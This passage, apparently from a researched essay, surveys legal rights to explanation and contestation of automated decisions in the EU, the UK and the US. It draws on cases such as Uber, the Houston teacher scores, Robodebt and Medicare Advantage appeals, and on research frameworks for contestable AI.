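Neither judgment settles what a bank must do if it can't explain its own model. The Dutch data protection authority addressed that question in an April 2026 draft, which PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes. The authority wants organisations to explain their systems in general terms beforehand and to explain a particular decision on request, normally within a month. The explanation of a particular decision should include the personal data used as factors, their weights, the intermediate steps, and how the data led to the outcome.

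The draft also shows what such an explanation can reveal. A lender in Finland automatically refused a man a loan. When he asked why, he learned that he would have got it if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. He could object to these reasons without knowing any statistics.

The draft sorts models by how easily people can explain them. Small regression models like the bank's are among the easiest, because an employee can follow the steps from input to output. For larger models, organisations can use LIME, Shapley values or counterfactuals, but the authority cites a study that found none of the available techniques explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it. For the most opaque models, the authority knows of no sufficient technique. Before using such a model, a bank would have to establish whether it could meet its duty to explain.

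Under the draft, asking a language model to explain itself does not count. In the draft's example, a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and explains that 3 times 3 is 9. This is a reason to accept the answer, but it does not show how the system arrived at it. The authority also relies on a 2024 paper which concluded that language models cannot explain themselves. Experiments on self-explanation do not fully support that claim, but they produced enough misleading accounts to justify the authority's conclusion. A law firm's article on Mondaq calls the draft one of the strictest positions so far, because the draft suggests that an organisation might find it practically impossible to use an opaque language model lawfully for automated decisions.

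The authority is less demanding about wording. It rejects a letter telling an applicant that he scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1" and prefers one saying that the amount he asked to borrow had the most significant impact on the refusal. The second letter is easy to understand, but it leaves out which group of applicants the lender compared him with, and a different group can change which factor is most significant.

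The draft follows the Luxembourg judges on secrecy. A genuine trade secret, or a concrete risk that people will game the system, may justify a shorter explanation but not the absence of one. The organisation must also tell the person that it has withheld something, why, and where they can complain. Public comments closed on 26 May 2026, and the authority planned to publish the guidance later in the year, according to its notice for the CPDP workshop *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

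### Enforcement against Uber and debt collectors

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending and deactivating drivers' accounts. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that Uber's system suspended drivers who had low customer ratings or were suspected of fraud, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The National Law Review, which does not name the company in its account, adds that the investigation followed complaints from 171 people, that no human had assessed the cases, and that the authority also found the company insufficiently transparent. The fine is almost 2 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover for 2025, about half the GDPR maximum for such a breach. Uber has appealed.

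Mills & Reeve point out that suspending people for poor work or suspected fraud is not unreasonable in itself. The authority objected to how Uber made the decisions, and some of the suspensions may have been deserved. The fine therefore doesn't establish that any particular driver should have kept his account. A driver who wants his account back has to contest his own suspension.

Smaller companies may be breaking the same rule without knowing it. Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026) reported in October that the Dutch authority had examined 29 debt collection agencies and found that some made decisions entirely automatically. Agencies used algorithms to search public registers and social media for information about debtors, then calculated the chance of collecting each debt. Many did not know which rules applied to them, so the authority thinks unlawful automated decisions are probably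 already common in the industry. The industry's trade association said it couldn't tell whether the sample reflected its members' practice.

Debtors may not know the rules either. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents that the authority published in April, nearly two in five did not know they had a right to human intervention, PPC Land reports.

### When a person makes the final decision

Article 22 doesn't help an applicant if an employee genuinely considers the model's score and then refuses her. Two newer European laws cover some of these cases.

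Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives affected people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Dziennik.pl (2026), a Polish news site, the institution must describe the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Saying that it "used a statistical model" would not be enough, but people have no automatic right to source code or technical documentation.

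Getting this explanation does not entitle an applicant to a review of the decision. Article 85 lets her complain to a supervisory authority that someone has broken the Act, but the authority examines whether the system and its use comply with the law, and it need not change the decision about her. Dziennik.pl advises people to watch the deadlines for ordinary appeals while their complaint is pending. EU lawmakers have postponed the main duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and until then people have to rely mostly on older laws.

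The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive will affect borrowers sooner. It applies from 20 November 2026 to most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not to mortgages. A borrower may ask for human intervention if the lender's assessment of her involves automated processing, even if an employee makes the final decision. That includes a clear and comprehensible explanation, a chance to give her view, and a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. A Dutch proposal would write similar rights into national financial rules. A comment on the proposal in the government's Officiële bekendmakingen (official publications) notes that it largely duplicates the GDPR in slightly different words.

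Under the GDPR's "solely" test, the applicant and the bank might first have to argue about how much an employee contributed to the refusal. Under the Directive, which uses "involves" instead, she could go straight to the explanation and the review. But the Directive does not require the bank to let her test its model, and it leaves the bank to review its own decision.

The GDPR's protection may also change, because the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR's rules on automated decisions as part of a package meant to simplify digital regulation. The Dutch parliament's summary of expert discussions from May 2026 records the criticism that such packages should make only technical changes, and that this one would alter legal safeguards (Staten-Generaal, 2026).

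### The United Kingdom

Britain has loosened its version of the GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. According to Mills & Reeve, the main change is that an organisation may now make significant automated decisions on the basis of a legitimate interest, without needing a contract, a legal authorisation or the person's consent. The rules remain stricter for sensitive data, such as health information.

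In return, the organisation must tell people about these decisions, let them make representations, and give them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. If a British bank automatically refused an applicant, she could therefore challenge the decision in much the same ways as an applicant in Austria, although the British bank could more easily justify automating it. She would have less certainty about the explanation, because the judgment in CK's case came after Brexit, so British courts may take account of it but are not bound by it.

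Mills & Reeve doubt that the new law would have made Uber's system legal. A company can rely on its legitimate interests only if the safeguards are in place, including a way to obtain human review.

### Reasons without a review in the United States

American federal law gives people who are refused credit a right to reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If it refuses her, it must either give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. It can't just cite its internal policies or say that her score was too low.

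Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives for a decision based on a scoring system must concern factors that the system actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not understand how it relates to creditworthiness. This requirement of faithfulness long predates the research on explaining machine learning.

Under the commentary, a lender may choose the principal reasons in more than one way. It may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. Suppose people who narrowly qualify for the invented bank's loans have, on average, an income of 38 thousand, a debt ratio of 35 per cent, two missed payments and one year in their job. Their average z is 0.5.

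| Factor | Her points relative to the average applicant | Her points relative to those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Debt ratio | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Missed payments | −0.9 | 0 |
| Years in job | −0.8 | 0 |

The first method ranks missed payments highest, and the second leaves only debt as a reason. The bank could use either, so two truthful, lawful letters could lead her to take different steps. The rule does prohibit the letter that named her short time in the job as the only reason, because that factor comes second by one method and doesn't count against her by the other. But she would need the averages to discover this, and Regulation B does not entitle her to see them.

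It also does not entitle her to have anyone reconsider the refusal. If the bank used a credit report, a separate federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets her get a free copy and dispute errors with the bureau. That would help with the namesake's missed payment, but not if the formula gave missed payments too much weight. She could sue over a defective notice or discrimination, but not simply because the bank had misjudged her chances of repaying.

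### New state rules

Three states will add rules on automated decisions in 2027, and the article on Mondaq compares their scope. California's rules apply when a system replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses must give notice before using such a system, answer people's requests for information about it, and in many cases let them opt out. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who reviews the system's output, knows how to use it and has the authority to change the decision.

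This is one of the clearest statements in any of these laws that a reviewer must be able to reverse the outcome. But the business chooses whether to offer the appeal. California's privacy law also exempts data that the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers, so it would seldom help someone who was refused a bank loan.

California gives employers another exception to the opt-out when they assess job applicants. Employers lose this exception if the system does not work for their purpose, discriminates on protected grounds, or measures something unrelated to the applicant's ability to do the job. Kyle Behm, the applicant who took the personality test, might have argued that it measured something unrelated to his ability to do the job, but he would have needed evidence of what the test measured and whether it predicted performance at work. Applicants rarely have that evidence.

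Colorado passed SB 26-189 to repeal and replace its earlier AI Act, though the new rules have not yet begun. The law covers decisions that a system's output materially influences, even if a human reviews the case independently. Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, which concerns employment, similarly covers systems whose output is a substantial factor in a decision. If a referee carefully reviewed an AI-drafted ruling, as Nevada's referees are supposed to, the decision would fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR but might still be covered by a test like Colorado's.

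Colorado's law covers hiring and other employment decisions, including those about pay. It excludes some fraud prevention, so a company that suspended workers for suspected fraud, as Uber did, might be exempt. American lawmakers have borrowed some concepts from Europe, but Mondaq cautions that American regulators may interpret them differently. None of the three states requires a business to disclose its source code or the learned numbers in its model.

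### Machine evidence in court

When a dispute reaches court, the judge may also have to decide whether a party can use a machine's output as evidence. In federal trials, proposed Rule of Evidence 707 would have applied when a party offered such output without an expert witness, if the court would have treated the same claim from a witness as expert testimony. According to the law firm Proskauer, the output would have had to meet the four conditions that Rule 702 already sets for human experts: it must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of them to the case. The rule would have exempted simple instruments such as thermometers and scales.

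The drafters wanted to stop parties from avoiding the test for experts by presenting a machine's conclusion without calling an expert. One of their examples was an AI diagnostic report concluding that a doctor had missed an illness.

The rule would help an applicant only if she sued. If she claimed discrimination and the bank offered its score as proof that she was a bad risk, she could demand evidence that the formula was reliable and that the bank had applied it properly to her. The second requirement might let her raise the namesake's missed payment. But the rule would not give her a copy of the model before trial. Federal evidence rules also don't generally apply at sentencing, so the rule would not have covered a risk score like Loomis's even in federal court.

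The committee responsible for the evidence rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting. It then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the agenda of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, thought the proposal was too broad because it might make courts scrutinise location data and surveillance footage that they now admit routinely. Other critics thought it was too narrow because it would apply only when a party admitted that a machine had produced the evidence, and so would not cover deepfakes.

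Another concern was that a party might need an expensive technical expert to show that a system was reliable, which would favour whoever had more money. That could hurt an individual who wanted to use machine evidence against a company, though it would also make it harder for the company to use such evidence against her. The Department of Justice considered the existing Rule 702 sufficient. New York City's bar association preferred pre-trial disclosure, which is closer to Roth's proposal that each side should be able to run the other's machine before the trial.

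In June 2026 the committee that oversees all federal court rules declined to act on the proposal and sent it back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

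### What the regimes have in common

The table compares the main laws that give rights directly to the person whom a decision concerns.

| Regime | Notice | Case-specific reasons | Access to inputs | Testing of the model | Human review | Power to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, solely automated decisions | Yes | Procedure and principles actually applied | Yes | No right for the person; an authority or court can examine secret material | Yes, where the decision rests on contract or consent | Implied by the right to contest; no stated standard |
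| Consumer Credit Directive, from 20 November 2026 | Yes | Clear and comprehensible explanation | Through the GDPR | No | Yes | Lender reviews its decision; no stated standard |
| AI Act, main high-risk duties from December 2027 | Yes | System's role and main elements of the decision | Through the GDPR | No | No individual right | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Information about the decision | Yes | No | Yes | Implied by the right to contest; no stated standard |
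| Regulation B | Yes | Specific principal reasons | Credit report only, under a separate law | No | No | No |
| California, from 2027 | Before use | On request | Yes | No | If the business offers an appeal in place of an opt-out | The appeal reviewer must have it |

None of these laws clearly lets the applicant run the model on altered inputs she chooses. The judgment in CK's case comes closest. It encourages institutions to tell people how a change in their data would have affected the result, and it lets a court examine information that an institution claims is secret. But under that judgment a bank could offer a single counterfactual that suits the bank, and an authority could examine the model without running the tests the applicant wanted.

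She has no clear right to compare her case with others either. The GDPR might let a court examine other people's scores to check an explanation, but it doesn't entitle her to learn whether the bank approved someone with the same record. The bank also doesn't have to retrain its model to find out whether equally accurate versions would have approved her. She therefore has no reliable legal way to find out whether the bank's reason, even if true, was decisive, or whether her refusal was an accident of how the developers trained the model.

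European lawmakers have left institutions to work out much of this. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation about the French family benefits agency's fraud detection system. The system, a logistic regression, covers 13 million households, and the agency selects about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. People could dispute whether such a selection is even an automated decision, because an investigator must still examine the household before anyone stops a payment. Schmude and colleagues observe that current laws lack clear instructions for putting rights to explanation and contestation into practice, and that courts could not hear every challenge. Most people will therefore have to use whatever complaints procedure the institution provides.

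The missing duty to reverse a wrong decision would not be hard to write, because EU law already places one on online platforms. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, a platform that has removed a user's post or suspended an account must consider the user's complaint, and may not rely on automation alone to decide it. If the complaint contains sufficient grounds to show that the restriction was unjustified, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. A bank that has refused a loan because of somebody else's missed payment has no equally explicit duty to reverse the refusal.

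## Does the chance to contest correct wrong decisions in practice?

Many mistaken refusals could stand even if the law entitled the applicant to a review and obliged the bank to reverse a refusal she had shown to be wrong. She would have to notice that something was wrong, decide that objecting was worth the trouble, get a hearing and persuade whoever heard her. People can drop out at any stage, and researchers have rarely followed them through the whole process. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations of AI in the British justice system, found no study of the effects on people whose cases an AI-assisted process had sorted, advised on or decided.

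Nearly two in five people in the Dutch authority's survey didn't know of their right to human intervention, and people who don't know of the right are unlikely to use it. The best figures for the later stages of contesting a decision come from American health insurance.

### How many refusals do people appeal?

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. About 33 million of them get it through private insurers, under an arrangement called Medicare Advantage. These insurers often require prior approval for expensive treatment. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), they fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. People appealed against 11.5 per cent of these refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the ones appealed.

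People appealed against 115 of every 1,000 refusals and left the other 885 unchallenged. The insurers reversed 93 of the 115. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the data don't show which refusals involved it, so these figures don't measure how well AI decides.

The success rate of appeals, about eight in ten, can't be applied to all the refusals, because the 115 that were appealed are not a random sample. A patient whose doctor has strong evidence is more likely to appeal than one whose doctor half expected a refusal. Suppose that every reversal corrected a mistake and every refusal upheld on appeal was right. The insurers were then wrong 9.3 per cent of the time if the 885 unchallenged refusals were all right, and 97.8 per cent of the time if they were all wrong. The success rate of appeals can't narrow this range. Even 9.3 per cent is not a firm minimum, because KFF points out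 that some of the original requests may have lacked the necessary documents, and the insurer may have been right to refuse those on the documents it had.

The share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5 per cent in 2019 to 11.5 per cent in 2024, yet more than eight in ten appeals succeeded every year. If people had already been appealing nearly all the strong cases, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the success rate should have fallen. There are probably many unchallenged refusals that an appeal would reverse, unless the mix of refusals changed over those years.

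KFF also gives figures for traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself and which requires advance approval for far fewer services.

| Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all insurers, 2024 | 11.5 per cent | 80.7 per cent |
| Kaiser, one of those insurers, 2024 | 1.6 per cent | 51.0 per cent |
| Traditional Medicare, ambulance transport, 2022 | 19.6 per cent | 26.3 per cent |
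| Traditional Medicare, hospital outpatient services, 2022 | 6.6 per cent | 22.2 per cent |
| Traditional Medicare, medical equipment, 2022 | 1.5 per cent | 63.9 per cent |

In the equipment figures, few people appeal and most who do win, which looks like an effect of selection. Kaiser's appeals are just as rare but succeed less often, though Kaiser is unusual in generally running its own hospitals. A low success rate is also ambiguous, since the original decisions may have been good or the reviewers may have disliked admitting mistakes. To find the real error rate, independent doctors would have to examine a random sample of all refusals, including those nobody appealed. Even patients who win have had to wait for treatment that the insurer ends up covering.

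### The Houston teachers' scores

Some people know that a decision is doubtful but have no means of showing it. From 2011 to 2015 the school district in Houston, Texas, rated many of its teachers partly by a statistical score called EVAAS, which counted for half of a teacher's appraisal for most of that time. The software company SAS calculated the score by comparing the progress of a teacher's students in standardised tests with the state average and allowing for statistical uncertainty. Teachers who scored below −2 went into the lowest of five categories, though the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

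The Houston Federation of Teachers sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, as Education Week (2017) reported. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas set out the facts in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). SAS kept its code secret from both the district and the teachers. The district did not check the scores it received or pay anyone else to check them. It conceded that a teacher could not work out her own score. The teachers' expert also failed to do so, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher had.

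Correcting a known mistake was not much easier. The district told teachers that it could not recalculate one score without paying to rerun the analysis for everybody, and that doing so might change all the other scores. The judge called this "house-of-cards fragility". Because the scores depended on one another, a teacher could not be sure her own was right without the data behind all of them.

Texas law already gave these teachers a hearing at which they could cross-examine every witness against them. The judge considered this inadequate, relying on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers had been able to question the laboratory's director, but they could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court overturned their dismissals. The Houston judge agreed that the teachers also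 needed a chance to test the result for themselves, and that a general description of the method was not enough.

Few of them seem to have reached a hearing. The union's president identified 12 members whose permanent contracts the district had ended because of low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or moved to another post without going through termination proceedings. They may have seen little point in contesting a score that nobody could check.

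The court allowed the claim about unfair procedure to go ahead and rejected the others, including the claim that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for decisions. It said the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". It did not find that any particular score was wrong. The district settled in October 2017 and, according to the union's announcement, which Ravitch (2017) reposted, agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers who could not independently test or challenge them. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard.

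Anyone with the complete data and code would have found a miscalculated score by running the calculation again. The lawsuit revealed that nobody in Houston could do this. Even a perfect recalculation would not have shown whether the score measured good teaching, which the judge treated as a separate matter.

### Robodebt and the burden of disproof

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a calculation that anybody could have checked, not a learned model. Welfare payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied a figure for the whole year. The scheme spread that figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the two differed, the government sent a letter asking the person to disprove the debt or pay it, according to the Law Society Journal.

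Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully declaring no income. She earned A$26,000 that year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation makes it look as if she hid A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work. Every figure the government holds about her is correct, so checking her file for mistakes would not help her.

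Before Robodebt, officials treated such a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and looked into about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. They contacted the person and could ask employers for information. Under Robodebt, the tax figure could produce a debt even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. People had to supply details that contradicted the figure, or face a debt and possibly a 10 per cent penalty, according to a passage from the official inquiry that Self-Employed Australia reproduces.

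Payslips for the right fortnights would have shown the error in each case, but the scheme left recipients to find them. Some could not respond to the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about A$2,000 each.

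Some people appealed and won. A minister later told parliament that, from 2016, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had made a series of decisions that questioned the legal basis for averaging (Australian Department of Social Services, *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). The department that ran the scheme neither accepted the tribunal's reasoning nor appealed against it. According to The Canberra Times, an appeal would have taken the cases to a higher tier of the tribunal and made them public. The department kept averaging the incomes of other people, who had no way of learning that someone with the same complaint had already won.

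The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, dates the scheme's start to a pilot in April 2015. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, at about the time the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful, and a settlement worth A$1.2 billion followed in 2020. The department could have found the fault years earlier by comparing a sample of its debts with payslips, or by counting how often the tribunal rejected them. But ignorance may not have been the main obstacle, since the same minister said that the government's first legal advice, before the scheme began, was that it did not fit the legislation.

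### Do explanations help the right people appeal?

A clear explanation of the averaging might have shown some recipients what was wrong with it and persuaded others to pay. One person interviewed for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of attitudes to automated decisions, said that you need an explanation to make an appeal. Another said that an explanation might show you there is no reason to appeal.

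UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports an experiment in which researchers in Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. The last two scores are above the middle of the scale, so people still leaned towards appealing after an explanation.

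The researchers concluded that explanations raised trust by making the process seem fair, and above all by making people feel that the court respected them. But a court can make people feel respected even when it rules wrongly. The reported results compare rulings with and without explanations, so they don't show whether people trusted correct rulings more than mistaken ones. The participants also had no real case at stake and no facts of their own to check an explanation against.

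Suppose a court rules against 100 people, 20 of them wrongly. Without explanations, 60 would appeal, including 12 of the 20. Explanations then deter 15 of the 60. If they deter a quarter of the would-be appellants who were judged wrongly and a quarter of those judged correctly, only 9 of the wronged people appeal and three more mistakes stand. If they deter only people who were judged correctly, all 12 still appeal and the court has 15 fewer hopeless appeals to hear. The average intention to appeal could fall by the same amount in both cases. Researchers could distinguish them by planting a mistake in some of the explanations, such as a debt that belongs to somebody else, and checking whether people who read those were more likely to appeal. Until someone does this, a drop in appeals is not evidence that an explanation is good. A drop is least reassuring when a language model wrote the explanation,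 since the explanation may be convincing without reflecting how the decision was made.

*Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) reports an online experiment in which explanations and a way to appeal made people rate a decision process as fairer. This finding is also about perceptions. A bank could raise its fairness ratings with an appeal form that never changed a decision, at least until its customers found out.

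### What people say they need

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists. They showed each person a mock letter from their own city and asked what would help them to object. The letter accused them of letting the home illegally and said that AI had helped to detect this. The scenario came from a system that Amsterdam had designed but had not put into use by January 2024.

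The participants also received feature attributions as an explanation. The street counted most towards the suspicion of fraud, at +3.87, followed by whether the person who reported the home was anonymous, at +2.5. But when the participants all wanted to know why the system had picked them out, they meant which rule they had broken and on what evidence. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one said. The figures explain why a computer might suspect a home, but a landlord can't answer an accusation of fraud by disputing which street her home is on.

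What participants would contest depended on what had gone wrong. Someone who had a licence could produce it, but someone who had never let the home would have to prove that they hadn't. Some participants began to question the system itself, but only in this second situation. Many objected to having to prove their innocence, and participants broadly agreed that correcting an AI's mistakes was not their job. A few wanted compensation for the time it would take. One thought that city employees should challenge the AI before sending the letter, a check of the kind Robodebt had removed.

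Many participants also wanted help from a third party who understood both the law and the technology and might know of similar cases. They thought a challenge to the system itself would be more feasible for a group, since several people with the same complaint could show that the system repeated a mistake. Such a group could have helped Robodebt's recipients while the tribunal's decisions were not public. Still, the interviews record what 21 people thought they would want after an imaginary accusation, and they don't show that any of it would lead to more correct decisions.

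### Do human reviewers correct the model?

Participants in Yurrita and colleagues' study generally preferred a human reviewer to an automated one, and European law relies heavily on human reviewers. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports experiments on court hearings in which people tended to see human judges as fairer than AI judges. This was mainly because they expected a human to reach a more accurate result and consider the case more thoroughly, rather than to offer a better chance to speak. Human reviewers may or may not meet these expectations.

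Ben Green doubts it. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms, and argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask. He thinks the policies also do harm, because a nominal human check makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency that chose it avoid responsibility.

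The Houston case suggests one way a human check can fail. Supervisors there also rated teachers on their classroom practice, and the teachers alleged that the district made supervisors match these ratings to the EVAAS scores. The district denied having such a policy, and the judge found enough evidence on both sides to leave the question unresolved. If the teachers were right, a poor classroom rating could seem to confirm a poor EVAAS score when the supervisor had changed the rating to match the score.

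By contrast, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed most of the refusals that people appealed, even though they were reviewing their own decisions, and Australian tribunal members repeatedly rejected Robodebt's averaging. Each of these reviewers was examining a particular case in which somebody had objected, rather than supervising a stream of automated decisions that were probably mostly sound. The objection could supply a document or legal argument missing from the original decision. That may explain much of the difference, though neither example is a direct comparison of the two kinds of review.

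An employee reviewing the applicant's refusal would face the same test. However careful he is, he has no reason to question the result if he sees only her file and her score. If she also sends him proof that one of the missed payments belongs to someone else with the same name, he has a specific error to correct.

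## What should a standard of contestability require?

An applicant who can prove that a missed payment in the bank's file belongs to somebody else has a strong case, but she can make it only if the bank shows her the file and gives her somewhere to send the proof. A standard of contestability would set out what the bank must do for her at each step. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that researchers and regulators have concentrated on people who don't know why an institution decided against them, and have given less attention to people who receive an explanation but can't verify or challenge it. Those people also need evidence, somewhere to take the dispute, clear standards and an effective remedy.

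Lawmakers can write such duties as precise rules or as open standards. The American rule that a lender must notify an applicant within 30 days is easy to check, but a bank can meet it with a letter whose claims nobody can test. The GDPR's right to contest a decision can cover problems nobody foresaw, but people may need a court to find out what it means. Precise rules seem to suit what the bank must disclose, and an open standard seems to suit judging whether a refusal should stand.

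### Designing systems that people can challenge

Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, reviewed the research literature and drew from it five features of a contestable system:

- safeguards that limit what the system can do on its own
- controls for correcting or overriding its decisions
- explanations
- a way to request human review
- tools that let outsiders examine the whole system

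They add six practices for the organisation. It should assess likely harms before building the system, let affected people argue over the design, test the system during development, monitor it afterwards, train the people who use it, and accept outside oversight.

One suggested safeguard is a second automated system, run by somebody else, that checks each decision. If the two systems disagree about an applicant, her case goes to a person. This would use predictive multiplicity without her having to ask. Alfrink and colleagues also want an explanation to include a justification, so the bank says why its decision was good as well as how it reached it. They describe the framework as preliminary, and it doesn't specify how much of each feature is enough.

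In *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan focus mainly on professionals who rely on models, such as lawyers who use software to find relevant documents for a lawsuit. They want these professionals to question a system while they work with it, rather than leave every challenge to a later appeal. For example, professionals should be able to see the thresholds and should choose them themselves. A loan officer with such a system would notice that the applicant's 0.55 was close to the threshold of 0.60, and could try altering some inputs before the letter went out. That might prevent mistaken refusals that nobody would have appealed. But the officer works for the bank, and he can't know that one of the missed payments isn't the applicant's.

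### Scoring a system

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring contestability with a questionnaire that covers eight properties. An assessor divides the score for each property by its maximum, multiplies by a weight, and adds the eight results to get a total between 0 and 1. One of the paper's case studies is a bank that uses a complex credit model, explains its decisions with LIME and reviews appeals internally.

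| Property | Weight | Bank's score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | 7 of 10 | 0.084 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | 3 of 10 | 0.021 |
| Explanation quality | 0.07 | 20 of 50 | 0.028 |
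| Total | 1.00 | | 0.513 |

Moreira and colleagues give the total as 0.44, which doesn't match their own rows. More seriously, a weighted sum lets a bank make up for a missing essential with good marks elsewhere. The ability to correct a decision counts only under adaptivity, so a bank that never corrected one could still score 0.90. On the questionnaire, a generated narrative with no insight into the model gets the same explainability mark as a method like LIME. Users rate the quality of the explanations, so a persuasive rationalisation could raise the total.

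A better standard would set a minimum for each requirement, and a bank would have to meet every minimum. The questionnaire is still a useful source of detail, with questions on whether appeals are free, whether they have a timetable, and whether people can see how often earlier appeals succeeded.

### Contesting as a formal argument

Another approach is to set fixed rules for the dispute itself. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) treats the dispute as a dialogue in which the institution and the person take turns, and a side loses when it has no strong enough reply. A claim without a reason is the weakest kind of argument. If a bank says only "we should refuse you", the applicant can deny it, and the bank must then give a reason. Arguments that rest directly on the system's input data are the strongest, and the ranking of other arguments depends on the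 context.

Arguments can also have numerical strengths. Suppose that an objection of strength a reduces a claim of strength c to c × (1 − a). The bank's claim that two missed payments justify its refusal has a strength of 0.8. The applicant objects that one payment belongs to a namesake and encloses a letter from the credit bureau, which gives her objection a strength of 0.9. The bank's claim falls to 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. If the bank replies, with a strength of 0.5, that the letter concerns a different account, her objection falls to 0.45 and the bank's claim rises to 0.44.

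A record of this kind would show which objections the bank had failed to answer. But somebody has to choose how strong each argument is, and those strengths determine which side wins. Dignum and colleagues rank arguments from the input data highest. This would favour the bank's file over her letter even when the file is wrong, although they allow people to dispute factual errors in it. Freiesleben and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about Algocate, an interactive tool by Henin and Le Métayer that generates evidence for and against a decision. Algocate needs a complete logical statement of the institution's norms and a ranking of arguments by strength, and few institutions could supply either.

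Dignum and colleagues accept that a computer could settle such disputes only if the institution listed the permitted kinds of argument and evidence in advance. They add that people might contest the list too. If they couldn't, the procedure would exclude unexpected facts, as the loan formula does. A formal dialogue also tests whether the bank can justify refusing her, but its justification may have nothing to do with why it refused.

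### Who should have to prove what?

Huang and Grote let law and practice in each field determine what evidence is enough to start a review (the triggering standard) and what evidence is enough to reverse the decision (the overturn standard). They expect the decision subject to detect the error.

That demand is reasonable at the first stage if the applicant only has to raise a specific doubt. If she says "That payment isn't mine," she should get a review without having to prove it, because the proof may be in the bank's records. She shouldn't have to find the faulty part of a model she can't see.

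The possibility of error that justifies a review should depend on what is at stake. Let p be the chance that the decision was wrong, r the chance that a review would correct the mistake, L the loss from leaving it uncorrected and C the cost of the review. The review is worth holding if p × r × L is greater than C, so the trigger is

p > C / (r × L)

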